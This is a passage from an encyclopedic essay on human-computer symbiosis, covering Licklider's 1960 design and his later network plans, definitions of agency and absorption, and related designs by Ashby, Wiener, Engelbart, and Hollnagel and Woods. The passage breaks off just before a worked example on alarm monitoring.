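# Human-Computer Symbiosis and Whether People and Networked Computers Could Form a Larger Agent

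## The question and the terms it needs

Human-computer symbiosis is the idea that people and computers can work together so closely that they do intellectual work neither does well alone. The American psychologist J. C. R. Licklider borrowed the word from biology in *Man-Computer Symbiosis* (1960) to describe a partnership he hoped to see before long. Later writers asked whether a person and a machine, or all people and their worldwide network, might form a larger system that has its own goals and includes people as parts.

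A person who cannot do her job when the network is down may be the network's user, its partner or one of its parts. Her dependence on it is consistent with all three. The evolutionary biologist Paul Rainey makes similar distinctions about the machine in the Max Planck Society's *When does a tool become part of an individual?* (2026). He suggests that evolutionary theory can help distinguish a mere tool from a partner, and a partner from a component of some new kind of individual.

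Some people are already in something like her position. In late 2025, METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, tried to measure how much AI tools speed up experienced programmers. It paid 57 of them $50 an hour to work on their own open-source projects and randomly decided, for each task, whether they could use AI. Some programmers turned the study down because they did not want to work without AI. Of those who took part, 30% to 50% said they were holding back some tasks for the same reason. One compared working without AI to crossing a city on foot after getting used to taking an Uber. Lower pay probably explains some of the refusals, since an earlier study had offered $150 an hour. Still, it had become hard to compare work done with and without AI.

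### Five claims that are easy to run together

There are at least five separate claims between "she can't work without it" and "she is part of it", and each needs its own evidence, though in conversation people easily move from the first statement to the second.

The first is dependence. A person depends on a machine for a task if they can't do it without the machine, or could do so only with an unacceptable amount of time, effort or money. METR's programmers depend on AI mostly in the second sense. They had a median of ten years' experience and could certainly write code unaided, but one of them avoided submitting jobs that they estimated would take two hours with AI and twenty without. Such estimates are often wrong, and in METR's earlier study AI tools made programmers about 19% slower. Nearly everyone in a rich country depends far more heavily on the electricity grid. The grid has no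 goals, and it barely responds to any one customer, since a kettle adds a couple of kilowatts to a load of many gigawatts.

Coupling, the second claim, is the degree to which two parts change each other's states. One part can depend on another with little coupling between them, as the kettle shows, and coupled parts don't necessarily think together. Some gym treadmills set the speed of the belt by the runner's pulse. When the pulse rises, the belt slows, which lowers the pulse, and the belt speeds up again. The runner and treadmill are tightly coupled in both directions, but they aren't solving a problem together. The runner also doesn't depend on the treadmill, since she could run in the park instead.

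Engineers speak of a joint cognitive system when people and machines perform cognitive work together. Erik Hollnagel, one of the founders of the field that uses the term, defines it as two or more systems considered together, at least one of which can control what it does. This definition is very broad. As Baxter points out in *Cognitive Systems Engineering*, it excludes a person alone but includes a person using any artefact, and the system's boundary depends on its purpose and on what the analyst wants to study. This third claim is therefore easy to make, but it can still be useful. Hutchins, in *How a Cockpit Remembers Its Speeds*, applied the same approach to an airliner coming in to land. As the aircraft slows, the crew must extend the flaps and slats on the wings at the right speeds, which depend on the aircraft's weight, or the wings may stop producing lift. The crew reads the weight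 off a panel and opens a booklet at the card for that weight. At 122,000 pounds, for instance, the minimum speed with everything retracted is 227 knots, and the landing speed with full flaps is 128. One pilot props the card where both can see it, and they slide small pointers around the rims of their airspeed dials to mark the numbers. Much of the remembering happens in the booklet, the pointers and the spoken cross-checks, so a study of only what happens in the pilots' heads would miss it.

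A system that remembers need not have goals of its own. Hollnagel notes that the purpose of a joint cognitive system is often just the purpose of the people in it, though organisations may have purposes of their own. The cockpit behaves as if it were trying to land safely, but so do the two pilots, and attributing the goal to the cockpit as well predicts nothing new. In an online auction, the bidders, seller and software work out a price together, which is cognitive work by any reasonable standard. Yet the bidders want a low price, the seller wants a high one, the site's owner wants a commission, and the system as a whole has no further goal. The claim that a joint system is itself an agent is therefore a fourth claim, and a much stronger one than the third.

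The fifth term is absorption, the change by which a person becomes part of a larger agent and loses some power to set goals, act alone or leave. Many people belong to a larger agent without being absorbed. A tenants' association can vote to sue the landlord, hire a lawyer and change its tactics when the first hearing goes badly, which makes it a plausible group agent (an organised collective that is itself an agent). Yet any tenant can vote against the lawsuit, settle privately or resign. A conscript in an army has lost most of those powers, so absorption doesn't require computers. It comes in degrees, and most jobs fall between the association and the army.

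### What counts as an agent, and as a goal

An agent is a system whose behaviour we can predict well by assuming it chooses actions to reach goals. The idea comes from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who called this way of predicting things the intentional stance. Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018) turned it into a calculation in *Agents and Devices*. They describe a system either as a "device", by listing which output follows which input, or as an "agent", by naming what it optimises, and then calculate from its behaviour how probable each description is. Neither description involves feelings or consciousness. A goal here is an outcome that the system's choices track.

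If prediction is the only test for agency, some objects pass by accident. A rock that happens to fit a pipe exactly blocks the water as well as if someone had chosen it for the job. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines agents as systems that would adapt their behaviour if their actions affected the world differently. A firm, for example, would change its prices if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price. The definition excludes the rock because the rock would not change if the pipe were wider.

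Their smallest example is a mouse in the middle of three squares. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and on the left otherwise. The floor is icy, so the mouse goes the way it intended three times in four and slips the opposite way otherwise. If it sets off to the right, its chance of getting the cheese is 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70, and if it sets off to the left, 0.30. If the ice gets worse and the mouse slips the wrong way three times in four, the two probabilities swap. A mouse that has learned this will set off to the left to end up on the right, which is good evidence that the cheese is its goal and running right was only a means.

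Thermostats are a hard case for this test. Suppose someone rewires a heater so that it cools the room. The thermostat would keep switching it on and off as before, so the thermostat alone is not an agent. But its designers would have built it differently had they known about the change, so the thermostat and the process that designed it together count as an agent. Kenton and colleagues treat much AI the same way. If engineers train a program by trial and reward and then freeze it, the training process is an agent, but the frozen program generally is not. An AI system that notices during a task that a command has stopped working and tries another would seem to pass the test on its own. Whether something counts as an agent can therefore depend on whether one considers the program alone or includes the people and procedures that keep reshaping it.

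### Mutualists, commensals, parasites and lodgers

Symbiosis means two unlike organisms living in close association. The botanist Anton de Bary gave the word roughly this sense in 1878, and biologists then argued for more than a century over whether it should cover only associations that help both sides. *Structural plasticity in root-fungal symbioses* reports that the argument is over and that textbooks use the wide sense. In everyday speech, people mostly still use the narrow one, so "symbiosis with computers" can sound like a promise that people will benefit.

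Biologists classify symbioses by how the association affects each partner's fitness, or success in leaving offspring. *A new lexicon in the age of microbiome research* (Bosch, Blaser and colleagues, 2024) describes three types: mutualism, in which both partners gain; commensalism, in which one gains and the other is unaffected; and parasitism, in which one gains at the other's expense. Endosymbiosis, in which one organism lives inside another's cells, as the ancestors of mitochondria came to do, can be any of the three.

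It can be hard to classify a symbiosis by who benefits. The single-celled *Paramecium* keeps green algae inside it. *Environment-dependent mutualism–parasitism transitions in the incipient symbiosis* lists the pair as a mutualism, in which the algae supply sugar and oxygen and get shelter and carbon dioxide. *Bodo saltans (Kinetoplastida) is dependent on a novel Paracaedibacter-like endosymbiont* cites it as an example of a host capturing a microbe for its own benefit, because the host limits the algae's numbers and they multiply faster when they live free. Both descriptions may be accurate, since the algae can get shelter and carbon dioxide and still do worse than they would outside. The stomach bacterium *Helicobacter pylori* raises its host's risk of ulcers and of one type of stomach cancer, but lowers the risk of certain other cancers and of childhood asthma.

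Partners that cannot live apart are not necessarily good for each other. In *Coevolution of Codependent Hosts and Symbionts*, Lynch, Joshi and González-Casanova (2026) find little direct evidence that many apparently beneficial endosymbioses help both sides. In their mathematical model of partners that need each other to survive, the relationship usually shifts towards the symbiont exploiting the host. Their result concerns cells, but people could likewise be unable to do without a machine and still be no better off for having it.

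Writers on computers have adopted these terms but have had to measure something other than offspring. Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry*, uses each side's payoff and counts the relationship as mutualism only if people end up better off than they were before AI. This is a stricter test than whether both sides accept the arrangement. A bargain guarantees each side only what it would get if the bargaining failed, and a strong party can make that outcome very bad for a weak one. The weak party may then sensibly agree to terms that leave it worse off than if the two had never met.

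Parasitism is a popular term to borrow from biology. In the Australian National University's *Smartphones* (2025), Rachael Brown argues that phones are at times parasites on their users, because some apps serve their makers and advertisers better than they serve the user. She judges this by the user's own goals. In *Can We Tell if ChatGPT is a Parasite?*, Hu-Bolz and Stovold (2025) look at information instead. They simulated a user who asks a chatbot more and more often, gets worse at finding things out directly, and so asks it even more often, while the chatbot keeps learning about the user. They assumed the user's loss of skill as part of the scenario and did not measure it in people.

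These measures can give different results for the same phone. It may make its owner richer but leave her less able to spend her evening as she intended, while steadily supplying someone else with data. Commensalism would describe a program that learns from a person's old public posts while the person neither gains nor loses, but the term would no longer apply if the program later competed with her for work.

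Of the borrowed terms, endosymbiosis comes closest to absorption. In September 2026 a working group, partly funded by Google, met to discuss whether people and AI might combine as separate organisms once combined into new forms of life. One of its organisers, James Evans, says in the Santa Fe Institute's *Could humans live symbiotically with AI?* that AI "in some sense becomes part of us". In absorption, however, the person becomes part of a larger whole.

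### An invented case: the claims office

In this invented example, an insurer employs forty claims adjusters, who decide what to pay on household claims such as burst pipes and storm damage. They all work through one AI system, which retrieves similar past cases for each new claim and recommends a payout. The adjuster accepts or changes the figure, then signs it. Every month the insurer retrains the system on the signed figures, so that its recommendations move closer to what the adjusters approve. Managers set the payout rules, decide what to train the system for, and can switch it off. Adjusters can resign. Most joined after the insurer adopted the system and have never settled a claim without it.

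Licklider imagined something close to this in 1960. A person and a computer would both find precedents before a decision, and their contributions would blend until they were hard to separate.

The retraining couples the adjusters to one another as well as to the machine. Suppose one of the forty adjusters always signs for 10% more than the system recommends on water-damaged floors, while the other thirty-nine accept its recommendations. If all forty handle equal numbers of these claims and each monthly retraining sets the recommendation to the previous month's average, the recommendation rises by a fortieth of 10%, or 0.25%, every month. That compounds to about 3% in a year and 35% in ten years, although nobody decided on the increase.

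The rise has a direction, but that doesn't make it a goal, because on these assumptions it would continue whether it bankrupted the insurer or pleased the customers. To find a goal, one would have to change what the payouts lead to, for instance by having a regulator fine the company for paying too little, and see whether the figures shift in response. They probably would, but if they shifted because the managers rewrote the rules, the managers' or the company's goals would explain the change, and the office with its AI system need not have any goals of its own.

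Dependence is easier to check than absorption, because we can switch the system off for a week and count the claims that get settled. Every adjuster is formally free to overrule the recommendation or leave, but one who has never valued a floor without help may have no basis for changing the figure.

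## Licklider's design for man-computer symbiosis

Licklider wrote in 1960 that many systems combined people and machines, but that there were not yet any symbioses of people and computers. He hoped his paper would help to bring some about. He had trained as a psychologist of hearing, had worked on the human side of American air defence, and had joined Bolt, Beranek and Newman, an acoustics firm in Massachusetts that bought a computer at his request. The journal received his manuscript on 13 January 1960, got a revised version five days later and printed it in March. Some encyclopedia pages wrongly date the paper to August 1962, possibly because he wrote a similarly titled paper with Welden Clark that year.

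### The fig tree and the air-defence operator

Licklider opened his paper with a fig tree and the wasp that pollinates it. The wasp's larva lives and feeds in the fig's ovary, so the tree can't reproduce without the wasp and the wasp can't eat without the tree. He took his definition of symbiosis from Webster's dictionary but added "cooperative" in front of it, so he meant the word in its narrow, everyday sense.

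The fig and the wasp show how close Licklider wanted the partnership to be, but they are a poor model for the rest of his design. Both have offspring to gain or lose, while a computer in 1960 had nothing comparable at stake. Neither sets goals for the other, whereas Licklider wanted one partner to set the goals. He explained this part of the design by contrasting it with two other arrangements.

Licklider distinguished symbiosis from two other arrangements. In the first, which J. D. North had called "mechanically extended man" in a 1954 report for the aircraft maker Boulton Paul, the operator supplies the initiative, the direction and the standard of success, and the machine only extends an arm or an eye, as a crane does for its driver. Licklider objected that such a system contains only one organism. In the second, engineers try to build a fully automatic system, find some tasks too hard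 to automate and give those to people. Licklider suggested that North might call these systems "humanly extended machines", and said the people in them were "there more to help than to be helped".

Licklider had in mind SAGE, the US Air Force network whose computers combined radar reports so that controllers could direct fighters against bombers. The historian Kita (2003), in *J.C.R. Licklider's Vision for the IPTO*, quotes a 1958 report in which Licklider complained that SAGE was too much a matter of "men aiding the machine". That report seems to be the first document in which he used the phrase "man-computer symbiosis", but an unpublished 1957 manuscript, "The Truly SAGE System", already contained much of the design. It listed the people such a system would need: scientists, engineers and other "thinkers"; "impedance matchers", who would help the thinkers operate the equipment; maintenance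 staff; and programmers. Only the thinkers were to be the computer's partners, while the others kept the partnership running. Some of these others look rather like the SAGE operators he had pitied, because they too would be helping the machine, so one system can apparently be a symbiosis for some of its members and a humanly extended machine for others.

### What one man's working hours can show

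Licklider still had to give some reason to believe that computers would help people think. Factories had long used time-and-motion studies to learn how manual workers spent their hours, but he could find no similar studies of scientists or engineers. So in the spring and summer of 1957 he tried to record what he did during the hours he counted as work. He soon noticed that keeping records had become his main activity, so he cut back on it.

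Licklider concluded that about 85% of his "thinking" time went on getting into a position to think, to decide or to learn something he needed to know. He once wanted to compare six experiments on how well listeners understand speech through noise. Each experimenter had measured the noise differently, so he spent several hours converting their figures. It then took him only seconds to see what he needed.

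If the figure is right, the possible gain is large but depends heavily on how much of the preparation a computer can do. In 100 hours of work, 85 would be preparation. A computer that did all the preparation instantly would leave 15 hours, making the work nearly seven times as fast. A computer that did half of it would leave 57.5 hours, making the work only 1.7 times as fast, or less once we count the time spent instructing the machine. Licklider also wrote that, to an embarrassing extent, he had been choosing problems by whether the clerical work was feasible, an effect this arithmetic leaves out.

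Licklider's study of his own working time shows that at least one capable scientist thought he spent most of it on chores, but not how common this was. He called his sampling inadequate and wrote that he hoped he was not typical but feared he was. He also relied on his own judgement to sort his hours into thinking and preparation, though the two can overlap, since someone who plots a graph by hand may have an idea halfway through. He was not a neutral judge either, because his "Truly SAGE" manuscript is dated 20 August 1957, which means he was designing the remedy in the same months in which he was measuring the problem.

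Licklider called the study "preliminary and informal" in its heading, but his colleague Fano presents it as firmer evidence. In *Joseph Carl Robnett Licklider*, Fano calls it "detailed and lengthy" and treats it as validating the case for the partnership.

### Who does what

Computers in 1960 mostly solved problems that people had already fully formulated, and a program stopped when it met a case its programmer had not foreseen. Licklider wanted computers to help earlier, while a person was still working out what to ask. He also wanted them to give answers in time to be used. To illustrate the delay, he imagined a commander trying to direct a battle with the computers of the day. The commander formulates the problem today and spends tomorrow with a programmer. Next week the computer takes 5 minutes to assemble the program and 47 seconds to run it, then prints twenty feet of numbers that only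 suggest a tactic to try in simulation. The computer runs fast enough, but the exchange between commander and computer is far too slow for directing a battle.

For the closer partnership, Licklider divided the work roughly as follows.

| Work | People | Computer |
|---|---|---|
| Goals | Set them and supply the motivation | No part, at first |
| Hypotheses | Form them and think of possible mechanisms | Turns them into models and tests these against data |
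| Data | Indicate roughly which data matter | Retrieves, converts and plots them |
| Evaluation | Define the criteria and judge the results | Makes elementary evaluations where the statistics allow |
| Rare or unforeseen cases | Handle them and fill gaps in the program | Has no routine for them |

He based the division on what each side did well. People were slow and error-prone but could change their plans as they learned, while computers were fast and accurate but did only what their programs specified. He admitted that this comparison needed many qualifications. He also didn't regard the boundary as permanent, and Kita reports that in the 1957 manuscript he saw little reason to keep either partner to "what, at the outset, appears to be his zone".

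The last row of the table is a problem for Licklider, because people in a symbiosis fill the gaps in the program, which is what he had criticized in the humanly extended machine. The difference must therefore be that people in a symbiosis also choose the goals and the criteria. If they stopped choosing them but kept all their other tasks, they would be working in a humanly extended machine, and someone watching them at their consoles might see no difference. The adjusters in the invented claims office are already partly in this position, because they judge each figure but their managers decide what the figures are for.

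### What had to be built first

Licklider named five prerequisites for symbiosis, the first of which was resolving the mismatch in speed between people and computers. A large computer was too fast and too expensive to sit idle while one person thought. Time-sharing addressed this by switching the computer rapidly among many users, so that each seemed to have it to themselves. His firm soon built a small time-sharing system for two users and later extended it to five.

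Building on time-sharing, Licklider imagined a "thinking center", 10 or 15 years ahead, that would combine a library with the computer functions he had described. Wide-band lines would connect such centres into a network, individual users would reach them over leased wires, and everyone would share the cost of the enormous memories and programs. Licklider usually justified time-sharing by its cost, but Kita doubts that this was his main reason. Licklider kept choosing time-sharing even though early systems could not support intensive use of graphic displays, which a close partnership badly needed. Kita thinks he did so because a shared machine also gave its users a shared store of information, which would mean that Licklider had always been designing for groups of users as well as for one person and one computer.

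Memory hardware was the next obstacle. Storing any sizeable part of the technical literature would take billions of bits and, at the prices of the time, cost billions of dollars. Licklider proposed to store only the parts that could be summarised most briefly, chiefly numbers and references, and to leave the rest in books, which he considered beautifully engineered. Much of the computer's memory would be permanent, with some parts that the machine could write to only once and others that it could only read.

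The memory also had to be organised so that people could find things by name or by pattern without searching through every item in order. Licklider's example was the "trie memory" of his colleague Edward Fredkin, which stores each item at the end of a path of letters. To file something under FIG, the computer starts at a fixed first register, which has one cell for each letter, and writes the address of a second register in the F cell. In the I cell of the second register it writes the address of a third, and in the G cell of the third it writes the address of a place that holds an end marker and then the item. FIR follows the same path as far as the third register, then uses the R cell. Looking up a ten-letter name takes about ten steps whether the memory holds a thousand names or a million, whereas searching a million names in order would mean reading half a million on average. A trie wastes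 space when the memory is small, but it suits people who half remember what they are looking for. Someone who finds nothing under "Egan, J. P." need go back only a step or two to find "Egan, James".

Licklider thought language might be the most serious obstacle to symbiosis. People give computers a list of steps, but they give one another goals. For example, nobody travelling from Boston to Los Angeles specifies every turn in advance. Adapting a remark by the mathematician Norbert Wiener, Licklider wrote that travellers keep reducing the amount by which they are "not yet in the smog". He saw two ways to give computers goals. An operator could call up ready-made routines by name and combine them like words, or programs could work out their own procedures for reaching a stated goal. He expected the routines to come sooner but called the implications of the self-directing programs "far-reaching".

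Those implications bear on whether the machine is an agent, because a program that can change its procedure to reach a goal shows the kind of adaptation that Kenton and colleagues use to identify agents. Licklider's partnership would therefore work better the more its machine resembled an agent, even though he reserved the choice of goals for people.

The remaining prerequisite was better input and output equipment. No computer Licklider knew of offered anything as convenient as a pencil and pad. He wanted a desk surface on which person and machine could both draw and write. He also wanted speech recognition, because a general could hardly leave work to learn to type. He thought a vocabulary of about 2,000 words would be enough, and that developing the system might take five years.

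Licklider proposed a large wall display for teams. He wrote that laboratory experiments had repeatedly shown advantages when operators coordinated informally by looking at one big display, compared with the more common arrangement in which they sat at separate consoles and a computer tried to coordinate their actions. He cited no particular experiment, so the claim is hard to check. If he was right, people who share a computer's picture of a situation may do better coordinating themselves than letting the computer do it, which is relevant to networks too.

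### Who steers after the early years

In the paper's summary, Licklider wrote that people would set the goals, and he did not suggest that this would change. In the body, he wrote that they would do so "of course, at least in the early years". He attached this reservation only to goals and motivation, and not to forming hypotheses or judging results, which he discussed in the next sentences. This is strange, because one might expect people to give up those tasks first. Perhaps he meant the phrase to cover the whole list. He did not say whether the machine, the pair jointly or some other people would set the goals afterwards, and he gave no argument from which a reader could work it out.

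Licklider also thought it entirely possible that machines would one day outdo the human brain at most of what it does, and he conceded them "dominance in the distant future of cerebration". He expected a "fairly long interim" first, in which people and computers together would make the main intellectual advances. An Air Force study group had estimated that machines alone would not do much thinking of military significance before 1980. Licklider wrote that this left perhaps five years to develop the symbiosis and 15 to use it, but that the 15 might be 10 or 500. If development ended in 1965, the interim would end somewhere between 1975 and 2465. That range is too wide to be much of a forecast, but widening it was prudent, because 1980 proved much too early.

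Licklider said openly that he conceded the distant future to machines to avoid an argument with enthusiasts for artificial intelligence. Kita shows that he had presented an estimate of 10 to 20 years to the Air Force in 1958, and that he was soon defending his programme there alongside two others, one of them artificial intelligence. The concession did little to weaken his case if he could persuade his funders that partnerships would matter most for the next couple of decades. So it would be a mistake to read the passage as a considered theory of how the partnership ends.

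It also leaves the question of goals open. A machine can think better than its user and still serve the user's goals, as a chess program does when a player uses it to study an opening. If people still set the goals while machines did nearly all the thinking, the result would be close to North's mechanically extended man, with the machine extending the brain instead of the arm. If the goals came from elsewhere and people did only the leftover tasks, the result would be a humanly extended machine, the only one of these outcomes that resembles absorption.

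People might also stop being part of the system altogether. Ivan Sutherland, who succeeded Licklider as head of the Pentagon's computing research office, expected something like this, according to Kita. In the 1960s, researchers often discussed a laboratory in which mathematicians would prove theorems with a computer's help. Sutherland said this laboratory would be useless if someone built a machine that proved new theorems by itself. He expected interest to shift, in the distant future, to computers that sense and act on the world directly, and he counted human beings as part of that world. People would then be something the system deals with rather than components of it. Anyone who fears that people will be absorbed into such a system has to explain why it would still need them as parts after it had become more capable than they are.

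### From one user to a network

Licklider's network of thinking centres took longer than he had hoped. In 1963 he addressed a memo to the members of an "Intergalactic Computer Network", a name he recalled in Pelkey's *Interview of Joseph Carl Robnett (J.C.R.) Licklider* (2016) as deliberately grandiose. The early time-sharing systems had so many bugs that his researchers had to put all their effort into getting them to work at all. No one pursued a network with real dedication until around 1967 or 1968. He said he hadn't known how much faster people can develop a vision than build the hardware and software for it.

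In April 1968 Licklider and Robert Taylor, by then head of the same Pentagon office, published *The Computer as a Communication Device*. Digital Equipment Corporation's *In Memoriam* (1990) reprints it beside the paper on symbiosis. Licklider and Taylor predicted that within a few years people would communicate better through a machine than face to face. They defined communication as "cooperative modeling", in which people build, maintain and use a model together. By this definition, two tape recorders playing to each other don't communicate, because neither does anything with what it receives. Each person comes to a project meeting with a different picture of the project, and the meeting succeeds if the pictures move closer together. This is easier when everyone can see and change the same model.

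Licklider and Taylor had recently tried a computer-aided meeting, at a project review that the engineer Douglas Engelbart organised. The participants sat around six monitors, and anyone could use a mouse to move a pointer on all the screens. Speakers called up their outlines and files as they talked. Licklider and Taylor estimated that the group did a week's work in two days, but they had no comparison group, and the participants were already enthusiasts.

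Everyone at that meeting was in one room, but a network would let such groups form over long distances. Licklider and Taylor argued that only a few people can contribute to any hard problem, and that those people often work badly as a team in one place. If they stay apart, they may need a year to do a week's communicating. In 1968 there were perhaps half a dozen communities of people who shared an interactive computer, and the leading ones together served about a thousand users. The plan was to give each community's computer a small "message processor". The processors would pass messages from one to the next, correct errors and let a user in one place run a program in another. The Pentagon's research agency was already planning a network of 14 computers. Licklider and Taylor put the cost at $16 an hour per user and expected it to fall. That was about what a working hour in Washington cost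 someone who flew down from Boston for the day.

Licklider and Taylor called the result a "supercommunity", made up of groups that shared an interest instead of a location. Its members would share programs, data and models, so it would be a joint cognitive system on a very large scale. Licklider and Taylor mentioned no goals for it beyond those of its members. They expected people to be happier because they could choose whom to work with.

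One part of the plan did address who would set the goals. Each user would have an OLIVER, a set of programs named after the computer scientist Oliver Selfridge, that would act for the user on the network and handle minor matters. It would record what the user read and bought, whom the user admired, what the user valued, and "for whom you will do what with what priority". In Licklider's 1960 design, people supplied the goals themselves, one problem at a time, whereas an OLIVER would act on its record of them while its user was busy with something else. Users could order it to stop taking notes, and Licklider and Taylor wanted them to have complete control over their personal files. They did not discuss what would happen if the record was wrong, or if users came to rely on it to tell them what they wanted.

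Licklider and Taylor worried most about access. They thought that whether the network did good or harm would depend mostly on whether being on line was "a privilege or a right", since a network for a favoured few might widen the gap in intellectual opportunity. They ended by joking that unemployment would disappear forever, because adapting the network's software to each new generation of computers would occupy the entire population of the world in "an infinite crescendo of on-line interactive debugging". People would then be helping the machine, as Licklider had complained they did in SAGE.

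## Other early designs that treated person and machine as one system

Other researchers of Licklider's time also treated a person and a machine as one system. The British psychiatrist Ashby (1956), in *Design for an Intelligence Amplifier*, had already described a machine that would solve problems too hard for its builders. Wiener (1960), in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, warned about machines of that kind two months after Licklider's paper came out. Engelbart (1962), in *Augmenting Human Intellect*, set out a way to improve people and their tools together. In the early 1980s, Erik Hollnagel and David Woods founded the study of joint cognitive systems. These four accounts differ in what they count as the system and who supplies its goals.

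| Design | The unit | The goals |
|---|---|---|
| Ashby's amplifier | A solving machine and whatever it has to change, such as an economy | A designer names them once, from outside |
| Wiener's coupled agencies | A person and a faster machine | The person has them, and the machine has a copy that may be wrong |
| Engelbart's framework | A trained person with language, tools and methods | The person's |
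| Hollnagel and Woods's joint system | The people and machines that together keep a process under control | Usually those of the people or organisation in charge |

### Ashby's amplifier and the people inside it

Ashby thought that solving a problem was a matter of selection, because any random process will produce every possible answer if it runs for long enough. His example was a 13-symbol equation from school trigonometry, which takes about 73 binary digits to write if each symbol could be any of 50. Air molecules turn left or right when they collide, and if we read each turn as a binary digit, the molecules in a cubic centimetre of air produce the equation's sequence more than 100,000 times a second. A doodling child would also eventually write the equation, along with many false ones, and becomes a mathematician by learning to leave the false ones out.

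Ashby measured selection in bits, so that picking one item out of N takes log₂ N bits. Suppose a man decides which of two plumbers to call, a one-bit choice. His secretary then finds that plumber's number among 50,000 others in the directory, a choice of 15.6 bits. The man's small choice determined the secretary's much larger one, and Ashby called this amplification. He compared it to a stoker who keeps a factory running by shovelling coal.

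To get the same effect from a machine, the designer couples it to the thing that needs changing. The machine disturbs that thing at random whenever certain conditions in it are not met, so the pair can come to rest only in a state that meets them. Ashby had built a small device of this type, the homeostat, in which four boxes of components acted on one another and moved four needles. Whenever the needles could not settle at the centre, the homeostat tried new settings from a random collection of about 300,000 until they did. If a bystander changed the connections between the boxes, the homeostat would search again. By Kenton and colleagues' test, this makes it a better candidate for an agent than a thermostat.

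Ashby wanted to use the method on society. A designer might ask for fewer than 100,000 unemployed, fewer than ten violent crimes a week and at least £500 a year for every family. The machine would then look for a form of social organisation that was stable under those conditions, "acting without further reference to the designer". A few people would set the conditions from outside, while everyone else would be part of the economy that the machine kept changing. Ashby suggested searching in a model instead of the real economy, but his reason was to save time.

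The objection Ashby took most seriously was that the search would take too long. If a solution has 1,000 components and each can take 100 values, there are 100¹⁰⁰⁰ combinations, far too many to try. If the machine can find each component separately, it needs only 100,000 trials, which take a little over a day at one per second. The method therefore depends on how far social problems can be divided into independent parts. Ashby thought they often could be, but admitted that nobody had explored the question adequately.

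He paid less attention to whether the conditions were the right ones. His machine would accept the first stable state that met them. Mass conscription would reduce unemployment, and a tenfold rise in prices would give nearly every family its £500. As the communication scholar Krippendorff points out, the designer of an intelligence amplifier doesn't need to know all the alternatives it chooses from. The amplifier might therefore find something its designer could not, but the designer may also not have thought to rule out conscription.

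### Wiener on machines that outrun their operators

Wiener argued that a machine can produce more than people put into it. Programs that learned to play checkers could already beat their programmers after 10 to 20 hours of practice. He accepted that people could probably come to understand any machine they built, but thought they might do so long after it had finished its task, when even correct criticism would be useless.

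Wiener compared the operator's position to ataxia, a condition in which a patient's muscles work but send back no information about where the limbs are, so the patient cannot stand. Similarly, an operator may have a working off switch but not know when to use it. Wiener's example was a bottle factory whose owner programs it for maximum output and goes bankrupt because he did not stop production six months earlier. Suppose the factory makes 100,000 bottles a day and sells 80,000. After 180 days, the owner has 3.6 million unsold bottles. A machine twice as fast would be better at the job he gave it, but if he took just as long to notice the problem, he would have 21.6 million unsold bottles.

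Licklider treated the difference in speed mainly as a problem of cost. Cheap computers solve that problem but not Wiener's, because some tasks must be done before the operator has time to think. For those tasks, Wiener wrote, people had better be sure that the machine has the purpose they really want and "not merely a colorful imitation of it". He expected trouble whenever "two agencies essentially foreign to each other" try to achieve a common purpose without fully communicating what it is.

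Wiener also compared the machine to a slave whose owner wants him to be both intelligent and obedient. He thought that clever Greek slaves must often have dominated their less intelligent Roman masters, although he cited no case. The bottle factory does exactly what its owner specified, so a better specification would help the owner. It would not help the Roman master, whose slave gets his way because the master relies on his judgement.

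Near the end of the article, Wiener considered the reverse case, in which a person works inside a much slower process. He wrote that fifty years in the development of science are like a day in an individual's life. A scientist therefore sees only a small part of the process she contributes to, and can only partly check whether it still serves the ends she cares about. Wiener called the scientist and science together a "double machine". This is the closest that any of the four designs comes to absorption, and the larger system is a human institution. Wiener did not say that science has goals of its own, and a scientist, unlike a conscript, can leave.

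### Engelbart's trained human

Engelbart, who worked at the Stanford Research Institute (SRI) in California, treated a person and their tools as one system, which he called H-LAM/T (Human using Language, Artifacts and Methodology, in which he is Trained). He argued that people solve complex problems by breaking them into small steps, doing some in their heads and others with tools, and that they need methods and training to put the steps in order. Writing an important memo, for example, takes planning, composing, typing and distributing, and the skill to decide when to do each.

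A change to one part of this system can therefore alter the rest. Engelbart imagined a typewriter with a pen-like reader that could copy any passage from an old draft. It would save some typing, but he expected it to help more by changing how people composed. If drafts were easy to rearrange, a writer could put down thoughts in any order and sort them out afterwards.

Engelbart also tried making a tool worse by tying a pencil to a brick. He and his colleagues wrote more slowly and less precisely with it, and their letters got larger when they hurried. He wondered what kind of records, commerce and science people would have developed if every pencil had been like that. He used the experiment to support a hypothesis that the means people have for handling symbols affect both their language and their thinking. The experiment shows that a worse pencil makes writing laborious, but it is only weak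 evidence for an effect on language or thinking, as Engelbart more or less admitted.

Engelbart's colleagues joked that he was trying to build an "intelligence amplifier". He at first rejected the term, which was Ashby's, because he did not expect to make people more intelligent. He changed his mind after asking where the intelligence in a computer is. He could trace a program down to its instructions, circuits and transistors without finding intelligence at any level. He concluded that it came from how the parts were organised, and that the same was true of nerve cells in a brain. By this reasoning, the amplified intelligence belongs to the whole H-LAM/T system, even if the person is no more intelligent than before.

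He still assigned the goals to the person, writing that the system's work is "subject to human motivation, purpose, and will". In his main illustration, an architect designing a building on a screen with the help of a computer "clerk" wonders whether sunlight reflected from the windows might blind drivers on the road above. The clerk calculates that one window will reflect strongly onto the road between 6 and 6:30 on midsummer mornings, and the architect must then deal with it. Ashby's machine, given a rule against glare, would have kept changing the building until the glare was gone.

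This is in some tension with the hypothesis about symbols. If tools change how people think, they probably also change which goals people can think of and which seem worth the effort. An architect whose clerk calculates glare in a second may start to care about glare. That seems harmless, and perhaps an improvement, but it means that the designer is redesigning the person who sets the goals along with the rest of the system.

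### What the control room shows about joint systems

Hollnagel and Woods named their field in 1983, four years after the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear power station, where operators had misunderstood what was happening inside the reactor. Their early definition of a cognitive system, quoted in *Engineering cognitive systems* (2017), required goal-oriented behaviour based on knowledge of the world. They later gave more weight to control, and the system became whatever combination of people and equipment keeps a process in order. According to *Work with technology*, some studies treat the control room as the system's boundary.

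The practical argument for treating person and machine as one unit is clearest for alarms. Woods, in *Cognitive Technologies* (1985), discussed analyses that treat a monitor and an operator as two decision makers in series. The monitor decides whether something is wrong, and the operator then confirms or rejects that decision. The invented figures below show how such a pair can fail.

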